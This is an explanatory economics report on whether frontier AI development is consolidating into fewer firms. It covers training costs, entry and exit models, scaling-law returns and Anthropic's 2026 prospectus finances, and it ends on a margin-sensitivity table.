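# Is frontier AI development narrowing to fewer companies, and why do companies leave the race?

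## What a frontier developer is and what counts as leaving

A small number of companies build the most capable general-purpose AI models, which power chatbots and software agents that can write, program and reason about almost any subject. OpenAI makes the GPT models that run ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, and Google makes Gemini. People in the industry call the leading edge of capability "the frontier". Working there has become much more expensive, and some companies have cut back or given up, so economists, investors and regulators now ask whether frontier development is narrowing to fewer companies. The answer depends a good deal on which companies count as frontier developers and what counts as leaving.

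### Training, inference and what they cost

A model of this kind is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. To train it, the developer runs enormous amounts of text and other data through specialised chips for weeks or months, adjusting the parameters little by little until the model predicts the data well. Further training then turns it into a usable assistant. Inference is the finished model computing an answer to a user's request. Both training and inference need computing power, or "compute". Training takes a great deal of it before the first sale, and inference takes a little more with each request.

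Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, divide the cost of an AI model into a large fixed cost for the initial training, a smaller fixed cost for each adaptation to a particular use, and a low variable cost of operation. They cite an estimate of $130 million for the compute that trained Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023. In late 2024, OpenAI charged about $1 for 100,000 tokens (fragments of words) from GPT-4o, probably close to the cost of producing them. Both figures are now dated, but the gap between them still shows why bigger sellers have lower average costs. Spread over a million users, $130 million comes to $130 each, but over 100 million users it comes to only $1.30. *AI and the Economy* (2026) concludes that industries built on AI therefore tend towards concentration.

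A finished model is a file, so copying it costs almost nothing. One customer's use does not leave less of it for others, a property economists call non-rivalry. Copying also makes open-weight models possible, since a developer can publish the parameters for anyone to download and run. Running a copy still takes chips and electricity, however, and *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) finds no support for the claim that AI has zero marginal cost.

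Economists use four cost terms to explain why a company stays in a market or leaves it. A fixed cost does not depend on how much customers use the model; research and training are the main ones. The marginal cost is the cost of producing one more unit, which here is one more answer. A sunk cost is money already spent that the company cannot recover by leaving. The opportunity cost is what chips, staff or money would earn in their best alternative use.

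Suppose a company bought chips for $10 billion last year. It could sell them for $6 billion today, so the other $4 billion is sunk whatever the company decides. The best offer it has to rent out all the chips for a year is $3 billion. If it trains a new model on them instead, it will also spend $1 billion on salaries, data and electricity. It can then sell the model's answers for three cents each, using chips rented elsewhere, at a marginal cost of one cent per answer.

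Training the model costs the company $4 billion in total, made up of the $1 billion it pays out and the $3 billion in rent it turns down. It must sell 200 billion answers to break even, compared with 50 billion if it counts only the $1 billion. At expected sales of 120 billion answers, it would take in $2.4 billion above running costs. That would leave a cash surplus of $1.4 billion, but the company would still be $1.6 billion worse off than if it had rented out the chips. The original $10 billion does not affect the choice. If chips become scarce and the rent offer rises to $5 billion, the break-even point rises to 300 billion answers, even though the company spends no more.

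*The Reverse Big Push* (2026) gives the same test as an inequality. A supplier trains a model when (p − c) × U ≥ F, where p is the price per unit of use, c the marginal cost, U the expected lifetime use (discounted to present value) and F the cost of training. In the example, p − c is two cents and F is $4 billion, including the lost rent.

With each generation of models, frontier developers must decide again whether to keep training new ones. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a simplified example in an early 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. A model that cost $1 billion to train brings in $4 billion the following year and costs $1 billion to run, leaving a profit of $2 billion after training costs. But the company spends $10 billion that same year training the model's successor, so it loses money overall. Quitting would end the loss immediately. Patel replied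 that a lab that stopped training would be profitable for a couple of months, then lose its margins because it would no longer have the best model.

### Who counts as a frontier developer

A frontier developer is a company that trains its own general-purpose models and keeps their capability at or near that of the best available models. "Near" is imprecise, and organisations that need a firm cutoff have chosen quite different ones.

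Some definitions are based on capability. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*, a statement from the industry's safety association, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. A developer can therefore trail the leader by most of a year and still qualify. The Forum chose a broad definition to include more of the companies that could contribute to its work. Its *Membership* criteria are even looser. They require the ability to "develop or deploy at scale" such models, which a company that only runs somebody else's model could arguably meet. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a 2026 brief from the intergovernmental economic organisation, also considers price. Its "AI Economic Frontier" consists of the models with the best performance available at each price, so it can include a cheap model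 of middling ability.

Lawmakers like to define frontier developers by compute because it is easier to check. Under California's SB 53, a frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). A "large" frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes the same categories in the enacted law. As chips improve, more companies will cross a fixed threshold, whether or not they are any closer to the leaders. Partly for that reason, the bill provides for a yearly review of the definitions. The definition also does little to identify companies that have left the race, because a company that trained such a model and gave up last year would still meet it.

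The research group Epoch AI instead uses a moving threshold, classing a model as frontier if it ranked in the top ten by training compute when it was released. Another Epoch AI page uses the top five, and there is no technical reason to prefer either number. A top-ten list also always contains ten models, however few companies own them, and any test based on compute can miss a developer that gets similar results with less computing power.

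*Musings on AI Companies of 2025-2026 (Jun 2025)* (2025), a forum post, considers stated aims as well as compute, counting companies that have frontier-scale training systems and are trying to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any cognitive task a person can. Companies can easily announce and revise their aims. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, noted that the chief executives of Microsoft and Amazon had said they were comfortable with others leading, while both companies still had teams apparently trying to build frontier models.

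Market share can be a poor guide to what a company can build, but investors tend to look at sales. Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, sets aside Meta's Llama and SpaceX's Grok because they "lack clout in the market". Korinek and Vipra report that at the end of 2023 OpenAI's models, sold by OpenAI and Microsoft, took 69% of spending on generative AI, against 7% for Google DeepMind. Less than a year later, OpenAI's best model had only about a 55% chance of beating Google's in a public ranking where users compare answers blind. Meta was giving Llama away at the time, so a sales test would have missed it, though it ranked among the top ten providers.

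Capability is the most useful of these tests for judging who has left, as long as the company trains its own models. The comparison should cover several generations of models, because rankings change too much from month to month.

### Exit and what resembles it

A company exits when it stops trying to train frontier models, whether or not the company survives. A company that sharply cuts its frontier work but still trains some models has made a partial exit. The best evidence of an exit is what a company does with its chips, its researchers and its next training run. Several other events can look like an exit from outside.

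A developer that falls behind has left the race only when it stops trying to catch up. Losing the lead is the event most commonly confused with leaving. Korinek and Vipra describe how OpenAI repeatedly released an update shortly after a rival's model had displaced its own from the top of the rankings. Commentators have written Google off more than once. In August 2026 Siegler judged that it had fallen behind again, but in December Pejic named it as one of the two companies still in contention.

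A developer that drops its video generator and consumer app to sell only coding tools has not necessarily left the frontier, because one general-purpose model can serve many products or just one. It has left if it replaces its general-purpose model with a specialised one, even if the business does very well as a result.

It is harder to tell whether a company has left when it pauses. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both held models back, and Siegler compared the moment to a caution flag in motor racing, when drivers slow down but stay on the track. He also listed less flattering explanations, including runaway spending and a shortage of compute. A company that pauses intends to resume, and although outsiders cannot see that intention, they can see whether the company keeps its staff and keeps adding chips.

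Whether a company has been bought is a poor guide to whether it has left the race. Google bought the British lab DeepMind in 2014 and later merged it with its other main AI group, and the combined lab now builds Gemini. Inflection AI, a start-up that trained its own models, was not bought, but in March 2024 Microsoft paid it $650 million for a licence and hired its co-founders and most of its staff. Licence-and-hire deals like this one can end a company's frontier work while the company continues to exist.

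Finally, some companies never competed to build frontier models. In their market breakdown, Korinek and Vipra group Hugging Face, best known for a website where developers share models, with Anthropic and Alibaba under "others". If Hugging Face dropped off such a list, the number of frontier developers would not change. Microsoft and Amazon are harder to classify because they tried to build frontier models but did not reach the frontier.

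### Two rival claims

Many observers believe that rising costs are leaving only a few companies in the race. Pejic argues that more money often leads directly to better models, so access to capital decides who can continue. He believes that Anthropic's stock market listing in 2026 gave it a source of funds that OpenAI lacks, and that the contest is now between Anthropic and Google. But he is judging companies by their finances and sales, and a company that is weak in both can train excellent models for as long as its backers keep paying.

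Amodei expects a slightly larger group. He told Patel that AI would resemble cloud computing, with "three, maybe four" players, because entry takes both huge sums and rare skills, and because a newcomer with $100 billion would lower the profit margins that attracted it by entering. Amodei runs one of the companies he expects to survive, but the costs he has in mind are real. *Musings on AI Companies of 2025-2026 (Jun 2025)* put the cost of a frontier training system at $5–7 billion in 2024 and $7–11 billion in 2025, and forecast $35–45 billion for 2026.

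Others point out that any given level of capability keeps getting cheaper, which lets new companies in. The OECD found that the price of using language models, adjusted for quality, fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. The number of developers grew over the same period, and models typically stayed on the OECD's economic frontier for only a few months. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) goes further, arguing that such models are becoming commodities. Its main evidence is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model that cost roughly a thousandth of what Amodei had projected for frontier training. That comparison needs some care because it sets one model's cost against a forecast rather than a rival's actual spending. Korinek and Vipra also note that training estimates usually leave out the trial runs before the final one.

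Open weights also spread capability. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) reports more than 150,000 published derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, and cites a coalition of developers and cloud firms that argues open weights strengthen competition. The derivatives give customers more choice, but adapting a finished model is a far smaller task than training one at the frontier.

Some evidence supports both sides. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was founded in March 2023 and had a model in the top three of the public rankings within 17 months. Korinek and Vipra took this to show that a newcomer could still enter the field if it was "willing to spend the requisite amounts", but that condition becomes harder to meet as the amounts grow.

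The two claims are compatible up to a point, because building the best model can become more expensive every year while matching last year's best becomes cheaper. People still disagree about how much extra customers will pay for the best model, since, as Patel put it to Amodei, a developer's margin depends on how good the alternative is. Gahntz (2026), in *Who Wins AI?*, treats this as one of two open questions, along with how much capital it takes to build a competitive model. In the scenario he calls "Brent Crude AI", models are as interchangeable as barrels of oil, yet only a few very large companies can afford to produce them, so commoditisation alone would not guarantee many competitors. Of his four scenarios, only "Big AI", where models stay distinct and capital barriers stay high, supports the valuations that investors now put on the frontier labs.

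## How rising costs and diminishing returns limit the number of developers

Training a frontier model costs several times more each year. But this reduces the number of developers only if costs grow faster than the market that pays for them, and the AI market has also been growing very fast.

### How fast training costs have grown

The best-known estimate of training costs comes from *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), by Ben Cottier and colleagues. They estimated the cost of the final training run, which produces the released model, for 45 models that were among the ten largest by training compute when they came out. Chips outlast a single run, so each estimate includes only the part of their value that the run used up. It also includes the cost of electricity and an added 23% for the network that links the chips.

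By this measure, the cost of a frontier run had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. At that rate, the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. An estimate based on cloud rental prices found almost the same growth, a factor of 2.5 a year, so the trend does not depend much on the method. According to Epoch AI's summary of the study, hardware made up 47–67% of the cost of developing a model, research staff 29–49% and energy only 2–6%.

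Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected costs to rise much faster. *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear* (Meyer, 2024) reports that he forecast $1 billion models in 2024 and perhaps a $10 billion model by 2025. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* reports that in April 2024 he put the cost of current frontier models at about $100 million, said that $1 billion models were already in development, and expected training runs to cost $5–10 billion by 2025–2026, or 50 to 100 times as much as current models.

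The newest estimate falls between the two. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, reports that training costs are growing 3.5-fold a year. This roughly agrees with two other figures on the same page. Training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown about 49% a year since 2023. Together, these figures suggest that costs are growing about 3.4-fold a year (5 ÷ 1.49).

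Poleg's *The price of the frontier* finds slower growth using Epoch AI's own database. Its chart of the most expensive training run to date shows the cost rising only about tenfold between GPT-4 in March 2023 and July 2026, to hundreds of millions of dollars, or roughly doubling each year. At 3.5 times a year, the cost would have risen about 65-fold. Secrecy may explain part of the gap, because developers publish little about their largest models and the chart can include only runs whose cost someone has estimated. Even so, no public evidence supports a $5–10 billion final run by mid-2026. Amodei's forecast looks much more accurate as a forecast of a developer's total research spending.

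### What the final run leaves out

OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) attributes only 9.6% of that to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments at various scales, generating artificial training data, and models that OpenAI never released.

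These numbers are rough. For GPT-4.5, the largest model of that period, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The low figures give a cost of $130 million and the high figures $1.2 billion. The $5 billion total comes from press reports of documents that OpenAI showed investors before the year ended. Even the highest figure for GPT-4.5 is less than a quarter of that total, so the final run would remain the smaller part under any plausible correction.

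Two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, show a similar split. Both disclosed their spending when they listed their shares in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million research compute budget and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million budget. MiniMax's share falls to about 12% if its video models are excluded.

A company that wants to compete at the frontier therefore has to budget roughly ten times the headline cost of a training run. A follower may need less, since it can learn from the leaders which ideas work and skip some of the experiments. If so, final training runs should take a larger share of a follower's budget. Denain and Wu note that MiniMax fits this prediction and Z.ai does not, but three companies are too few to settle the question.

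Total compute budgets, which include inference, have grown about as fast as training costs. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) estimates that spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Both companies have so far been able to raise the money. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Hutcheson, 2026) concludes from Anthropic's expansion that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit. There is some strain, though, among the companies that build the data centers. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that combined capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026.

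The supply of chips also limits the number of developers. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5 times a year, half as fast as training compute, so if both trends continued, the largest training run would need twice the share of new chips every year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone used 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If staying at the frontier came to require a quarter of the world's total, at most four developers could do so, regardless of how much money others raised.

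### How many firms a market can hold

In a textbook model that goes back to the French economist Augustin Cournot, cost and market size together determine the number of firms. The model has n identical firms selling the same product. Each firm chooses how much to produce, q, at a cost of c per unit. The price p falls linearly as the firms' total output Q rises: p = a − bQ.

A firm that sells one more unit gains the margin p − c on it, but it also lowers the price by b on all q units that it sells. It stops expanding when the two are equal, at p − c = bq. Since Q = nq, this gives q = (a − c)/(b(n + 1)). The firm's profit before fixed costs is its margin times its output, or bq², so each firm earns

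S/(n + 1)², where S = (a − c)²/b.

S measures the size of the market. Twice as many customers of the same kind would halve b and so double S.

If every firm must also pay a fixed cost F to take part, all n firms can cover it only if S/(n + 1)² is at least F. The market therefore supports √(S/F) − 1 firms, rounded down.

With a market size S of 100 and a fixed cost F of 4, the market supports four firms. Each earns 100/25 = 4, which just covers the fixed cost, and a fifth firm would cut each firm's earnings to 2.8. If F rises to 16 and S stays the same, only one firm can survive, because two would earn only 11.1 each. If S also rises fourfold, to 400, the market supports four firms again, because the number of firms depends only on the ratio of S to F.

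Revenue has so far kept up with training costs. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and then grew 3.5-fold by August 2026, from $30 billion to $105 billion. Training costs grew about 3.5-fold a year. On these figures, the model gives no reason to expect fewer developers. The comparison is loose, however, because revenue also has to pay for inference, which S leaves out, and the two companies may have won some of their sales from other developers.

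The number of developers that the market can support depends heavily on how long its unusual growth lasts. Few industries double in a year, yet even doubling would not keep up with costs that grow 3.5-fold a year. At those rates, a market with room for four firms would have room for two after one year and one after two years.

The model also assumes that firms choose quantities and let the price adjust. If they instead sold identical AI models and undercut each other on price, two firms would be enough to drive the price down to marginal cost. Neither could then recover F, so the market would support only one. Differences between products let more firms survive, because a firm can charge more to customers its AI model suits better. The formula also leaves out that a large company may keep training AI models that lose money if they protect its search engine or help sell its cloud services.

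### The case for a natural monopoly

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two or more. If two developers each train a model, they pay for training twice, plus the cost of answering users' requests. A single developer serving the same users would pay for training only once. Vipra and Korinek (2023) argue in *Market concentration implications of foundation models* that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly because training costs so much and each further use costs so little.

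Vipra and Korinek described several other forces that limit the number of developers. One company can produce several models for different uses more cheaply than separate companies could. The first to market gains an advantage, though it has to keep spending on products and distribution to hold it. Data, chips and skilled staff are all in limited supply. In a memo leaked in May 2023, a senior Google engineer argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had any significant protection from new competitors. Vipra and Korinek disagreed about the frontier, where they expected one producer or a small number, but they expected intense competition behind it.

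The argument shows that one supplier would be cheapest, but not that only one will survive. In the four-firm example above, three of the four fixed costs are duplicates, yet all four firms break even and none has a reason to leave. Natural monopolies in electricity and water also rely on cables and pipes that last for decades, whereas a frontier model is out of date within months. The incumbent must therefore pay again for each generation, which gives a well-funded rival another chance. OpenAI was the clear leader when Vipra and Korinek wrote, but Anthropic had overtaken it in revenue by August 2026, according to You and Bye's figures.

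Inference is also a larger cost than in the simplest version of the argument. In 2024 OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on inference compute, about a quarter of its combined spending on inference and research. If inference's share grows, a developer gains less from spreading its research costs over more users.

There is little sign so far of one company pulling ahead in quality. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, found that the gap between the top models was shrinking and that competition was moving towards cost, reliability and usefulness. This evidence favours Vipra and Korinek's weaker prediction, of a small number of producers, over their stronger one, of a single producer.

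*The End of the Foundation Model Era* argues that the fixed cost F is partly a product of how developers raise money. Cloud companies have invested in AI developers, which spend much of the money renting chips from those same companies. The higher spending then helps to justify a higher valuation at the next round of investment. Known efficiency techniques could also reduce F. Developers largely choose how much to spend, which changes the entry model considerably.

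### When firms choose their own costs

In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), the economist John Sutton distinguished two kinds of sunk cost. An exogenous sunk cost is a set amount that a firm must spend to enter a market, such as the cost of the smallest efficient factory. An endogenous sunk cost is an amount that a firm chooses to spend to make buyers prefer its product, usually on research or advertising. A bigger market supports more firms when these costs are exogenous, but it may not when they are endogenous, because winning becomes more valuable and every firm spends more.

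In a version of Sutton's model, buyers spend a total of M and compare firms by quality for the price. With n equal firms, each earns M/n² before fixed costs. Reaching quality u costs F = u<sup>β</sup>, so a 1% improvement in quality raises the cost by about β%. A larger β means stronger diminishing returns to spending.

Each firm raises its quality until a further 1% would cost as much as it brings in. In this model that happens when βF = 2M(n − 1)²/n³. The firm also has to cover its costs, so F cannot exceed M/n². Putting the two together gives

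(n − 1)²/n ≤ β/2.

M cancels out, so the size of the market no longer affects the number of firms. If β is 4.5, the market supports four firms. Each spends 6.25 when M = 100 and 25 when M = 400, but the number of firms stays the same. In the earlier model, quadrupling the market from S = 100 with F fixed at 4 would have made room for nine firms.

Sutton showed, more generally but less exactly, that where spending on quality wins enough customers, the largest firm's market share stays above some minimum however large the market becomes. He tested the idea on 20 food and drink industries in six countries. Larger national markets tended to be less concentrated in industries that advertised little, but not in those that advertised heavily.

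If Sutton's account fits AI, market growth is partly why training has become so expensive, and growth alone will not bring in more developers. Costs and revenue have risen at similar rates, but this is weak evidence for the account, because the same thing would happen if developers just spent whatever they could raise.

Sutton's *Technology and Market Structure* (1998) also explains that a market can split into niches, each with a different leader, when groups of buyers want different things and research for one group does little for the others. General-purpose models make such a split harder because the same research can improve a model's programming, legal analysis and medical advice. A developer that spends more can therefore improve its position in all three areas at once.

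### What ten times the compute buys

How strongly returns diminish is partly a technical question, and researchers have measured it with scaling laws. These relate a model's compute to its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Some loss is unavoidable, since nobody can predict every next word. The rest, the reducible loss, falls as a power of the compute C:

loss = E + kC<sup>−α</sup>,

where E is the unavoidable part and k is a constant.

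At α = 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10<sup>−0.05</sup>, or 0.89, a cut of about 11%. Halving that loss would take about a million times the compute. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI fitted an exponent close to 0.05 in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), although their formula had no term for unavoidable loss. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, separated reducible from unavoidable loss, and its fit implies an exponent of about 0.15. Returns still diminish at that exponent, but much less steeply, since ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by 29% and a hundred times cuts it by half.

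Each cut therefore costs a leading company far more than the last. If the first 11% cut raises the cost of a training run from $100 million to $1 billion, the next raises it to $10 billion and the one after that to $100 billion, unless chips or methods improve. At some point the next cut may cost more than any company expects to earn from it.

Diminishing returns also help the leader's rivals. With a scaling exponent α of 0.05, a developer with half the leader's compute has a reducible loss only 3.5% higher, and one with a tenth has a loss 12% higher. By Epoch AI's figures, frontier training compute doubles every 5.2 months, so a developer with half the leader's compute is using what the leader used only about five months earlier, and one with a tenth is about 17 months behind. Better methods can narrow the gap further, and the cost of matching a given capability has fallen quickly.

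Equal gains in measured capability have also required ever larger sums. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has risen by a steady 14 points a year since late 2024, while the cost of training has multiplied by 3.5 each year. But a new method can increase the gains from a given amount of spending. The index was rising by only six points a year before developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

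*The End of the Foundation Model Era* argues that returns had already begun to fall between GPT-3 and GPT-4. The score on a broad test of academic knowledge rose from about 70% to 86.4%, a smaller jump than in the previous generation, at well over ten times the cost. But the share of wrong answers fell from about 30% to less than 14%, which would be a large improvement for a customer who has to correct the mistakes.

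Diminishing returns in one kind of training also lead developers to shift spending to another. OpenAI had increased training compute about a hundredfold with each full generation of GPT, but it used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* takes this as proof that frontier capability no longer requires enormous initial training. Epoch AI, however, expected the increases to resume once developers had more compute relative to the size of their training runs. The paper's conclusion is correct only if OpenAI's change of method is permanent, and a single generation is not enough evidence of that.

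None of these measures shows how much an improvement is worth to a buyer. If a software agent has to complete 100 steps in a row and has a 1% chance of failing at each, it will finish 37% of its tasks. Cutting the failure rate to 0.5% raises that to 61%. For a company that pays a programmer $100 an hour, a model that saves one more hour a week than its rival is worth over $400 a month more, so a $100 discount on the rival would not make up the difference.

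If small gains are worth this much, diminishing improvements in an AI model's loss do not lead to diminishing financial returns. In Sutton's model, quality means whatever buyers will pay for, and the number of firms depends on how quickly that quality rises with spending.

| Increase in what buyers will pay when a developer spends ten times more | β | Firms the market holds |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 20 | 11 |
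| 26% | 10 | 6 |
| 58% | 5 | 4 |
| 216% | 2 | 2 |

In the first row, willingness to pay rises only as fast as the reducible loss falls at an exponent of 0.05, which leaves room for eleven developers even at enormous cost. In the last row, ten times the spending roughly triples what buyers will pay, and only two developers remain. The model is too simple to forecast the number of AI companies, but it shows why estimates of the loss exponent cannot settle how many developers the market can support. Stanford HAI's finding that capability no longer clearly separates the leading models points towards the upper rows, but the rapid growth in revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic suggests that many buyers still pay for the best model they can get.

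### When a company should leave

When a market can support fewer firms, some must leave, but the entry model does not show which ones or when. As a basic rule, a company should leave when staying is worth less than the best other use of its assets, such as renting out its chips, licensing its technology, or moving its researchers to another product. The value of staying is what the company expects to earn from frontier work minus what it still has to spend on it.

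Sunk costs don't count for or against leaving the race, because they are the same whether the company stays or goes. Past spending matters only through the assets the company still has. An obsolete model may be worth nothing, but a data centre can be worth a great deal to someone else. *The finances of AI* puts the upfront cost of a typical one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion. When chips are scarce, the owner could recover much of that by renting out or selling the data centre, which makes leaving more attractive even if the company's models are doing as well as before.

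Uncertainty gives a company a reason to delay deciding whether to leave. For example, a company might face a $1 billion loss this year if it continues. Next year it will learn whether the market is good, making the business worth $5 billion, or bad, in which case continuing would lose $6 billion, with equal odds of each. If it had to commit now for both years, it would expect to lose $1.5 billion and should leave at once. But because it can quit next year if the market is bad, staying for now has an expected value of $1.5 billion (half of $5 billion, minus this year's $1 billion loss).

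The company could also leave now and come back later. If returning next year would cost $1 billion, it could avoid this year's loss and expect to make $2 billion by returning only if the market turns out well. If returning would cost $4 billion, the same plan would be worth only $0.5 billion, so the company should stay. Leaving and staying are worth the same if returning costs $2 billion.

*Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (Avinash Dixit, 1989) derives the general result that when entry involves a sunk cost and future prices are uncertain, a firm waits to enter until the price is well above its full cost, then stays until the price is well below its running cost. Between those two prices, firms neither enter nor leave. Greater uncertainty widens the gap. It may therefore be rational for a frontier developer to continue through years of losses, especially if it would struggle to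 rebuild its research team. The same reasoning favours a partial exit, since a small team costs less to run and still allows the developer to return.

Rivals may also wait because they hope someone else will give up first, which economists call a war of attrition. For example, a company might lose $2 billion a year while its competitor remains, but gain $10 billion if the competitor leaves. It should stay another year only if it sees at least a 20% chance that the competitor will leave in that time.

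Pankaj Ghemawat and Barry Nalebuff predicted in *Exit* (1985) that the larger of two firms leaves a declining market first. They assumed that the firms know each other's costs and that each must either run at full capacity or close. As demand shrinks, the large firm eventually could not make a profit even on its own, while the small one still could. The small firm can therefore always outlast the large one. The large firm foresees this and leaves as soon as sharing the market becomes unprofitable. Little of this applies to frontier AI, where demand is growing and a developer can rent out some of its chips without closing.

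Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole's *A Theory of Exit in Duopoly* (1986) fits better because it does not require a declining market. In their model, neither firm knows the other's costs. The longer a rival stays, the more likely its costs are low, and the firm with the higher costs eventually gives up. It may leave without any bad news about its own business, just because the rival is still there.

Costs in this model include opportunity costs, so a company with a lucrative alternative use for its chips may leave before one with a weaker AI model but no such alternative. But the prediction assumes two firms and no newcomers. If fast followers can keep entering, a company that outlasts its rival will not have the market to itself for long, so it has less to gain by staying.

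## What it costs Anthropic and OpenAI to stay

Anthropic and OpenAI were both private for most of the race, so outsiders had to guess what it cost them to stay in it. Anthropic's costs became much clearer on October 26, 2026, when it filed a prospectus for its stock market listing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. An amendment on November 2 added its third-quarter results. OpenAI is still private, but journalists have obtained its audited accounts for 2025 and some later figures that it gave investors.

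### Anthropic's profit and its $80 billion loss

Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, 2026). It had an operating loss of $693 million. Excluding share-based pay and non-cash charitable contributions, it made an adjusted operating profit of about $1.6 billion, or 10% of revenue.

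It also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion, of which $72.4 billion came from revaluing its convertible notes. A convertible note is a loan that turns into shares. Suppose an investor lends a company $1 billion on notes that convert into 10 million shares, worth $100 each at the time. If the shares rise to $500, the notes are worth $5 billion, and the company records a $4 billion loss without paying anyone that money. When the notes convert, the debt disappears and the other shareholders own a smaller part of the company.

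This kind of charge therefore grows when a company does well, and the company's investors record a matching gain. Amazon, a large Anthropic investor, marked up its holdings in private companies by $12.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026, mostly because of Anthropic, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute, which it calls "compute efficiency", is a more useful figure for judging whether it can afford to stay. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) calculates that the company took in less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on compute in the last quarter of 2025. By the second quarter of 2026 it took in $2.08, with revenue of $11.6 billion and compute costs of $5.6 billion. Its adjusted operating margin, the share of revenue left as adjusted profit, rose from −13% in the first quarter to 19% in the second.

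In the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue rose 47% to $17 billion, but its operating expenses rose faster, from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The adjusted margin fell to 15%, and price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic had too little compute under long contracts and spent $5 billion on short-term rentals, which the company said cost "significantly more". A growing developer can avoid the higher price by reserving capacity years ahead, but it must then pay for that capacity even if it has too few customers to use it.

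### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Published totals for Anthropic's future commitments differ by hundreds of billions of dollars, mainly because the October filing left the overall figure blank. Tully added up seven contracts for infrastructure services and leased equipment and got $630 billion. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put the commitments at roughly $800 billion. In the November amendment, Anthropic gave its own total of about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure.

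The company's total covers purchase commitments and leases in general, including some that it signed after the end of September, so it is broader than Tully's seven contracts. Part of the increase comes from new commitments. For example, Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud grew from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion between the two filings. The larger total excludes an estimated $150–175 billion in compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Adding those payments brings the total above $1 trillion.

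By Tully's count, Anthropic must pay 70% of the $630 billion, or $441 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity. If the company's $895.4 billion total includes all seven contracts, the binding part is between $441 billion and about $706 billion, depending on how much of the other $265.4 billion Anthropic could cancel. Some contracts are easier to end. Either side can end Anthropic's rental of SpaceX's chips on 90 days' notice, so Anthropic could also lose that capacity when it needs it most.

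The payments stretch over about two decades, according to Rijo. Cape Fear Advisors describe a 20-year lease on a data centre campus in Kentucky, where the capacity arrives only in late 2027 and early 2028. Anthropic has also begun to buy chips for data centres that other companies operate. This is a large change, because it spent $482 million on equipment and other capital goods in the first half of 2026. Owning chips will tie up more cash, although Anthropic could sell them if it left the race.

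Anthropic had $122 billion in cash and short-term investments to put toward these commitments when it filed in October. In November, it reported that it had $146.6 billion available at the end of September, including a credit line. Its share offering then raised a record $81.3 billion, according to *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026). The cash, credit line and offering total about $228 billion, or roughly half of the $441 billion. The rest will have to come from customers or investors.

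### What happens if revenue falls short

The second-quarter figures show how much room for error Anthropic has. For every $100 of revenue, it spent about $48 on compute and $33 on everything else, leaving $19. If the compute bill is fixed and other costs move with revenue,

margin = 1 − v − 1/e,

where v is other costs as a share of revenue (0.33) and e is revenue per dollar of compute (2.08). When revenue falls short of plan, e falls in proportion. The last column of the table shows what happens if Anthropic cannot reduce its other costs either.

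| Revenue below plan | Revenue per dollar of compute | Margin if only compute is fixed | Margin if all costs are fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.08 | 19% | 19% |
| 10% | 1.88 | 14% | 10% |
| 20% | 1.67 | 7% | −1% |
| 30% | 1.46 | −2% | −16% |
| 50% | 1.04 | −29% | −62% |

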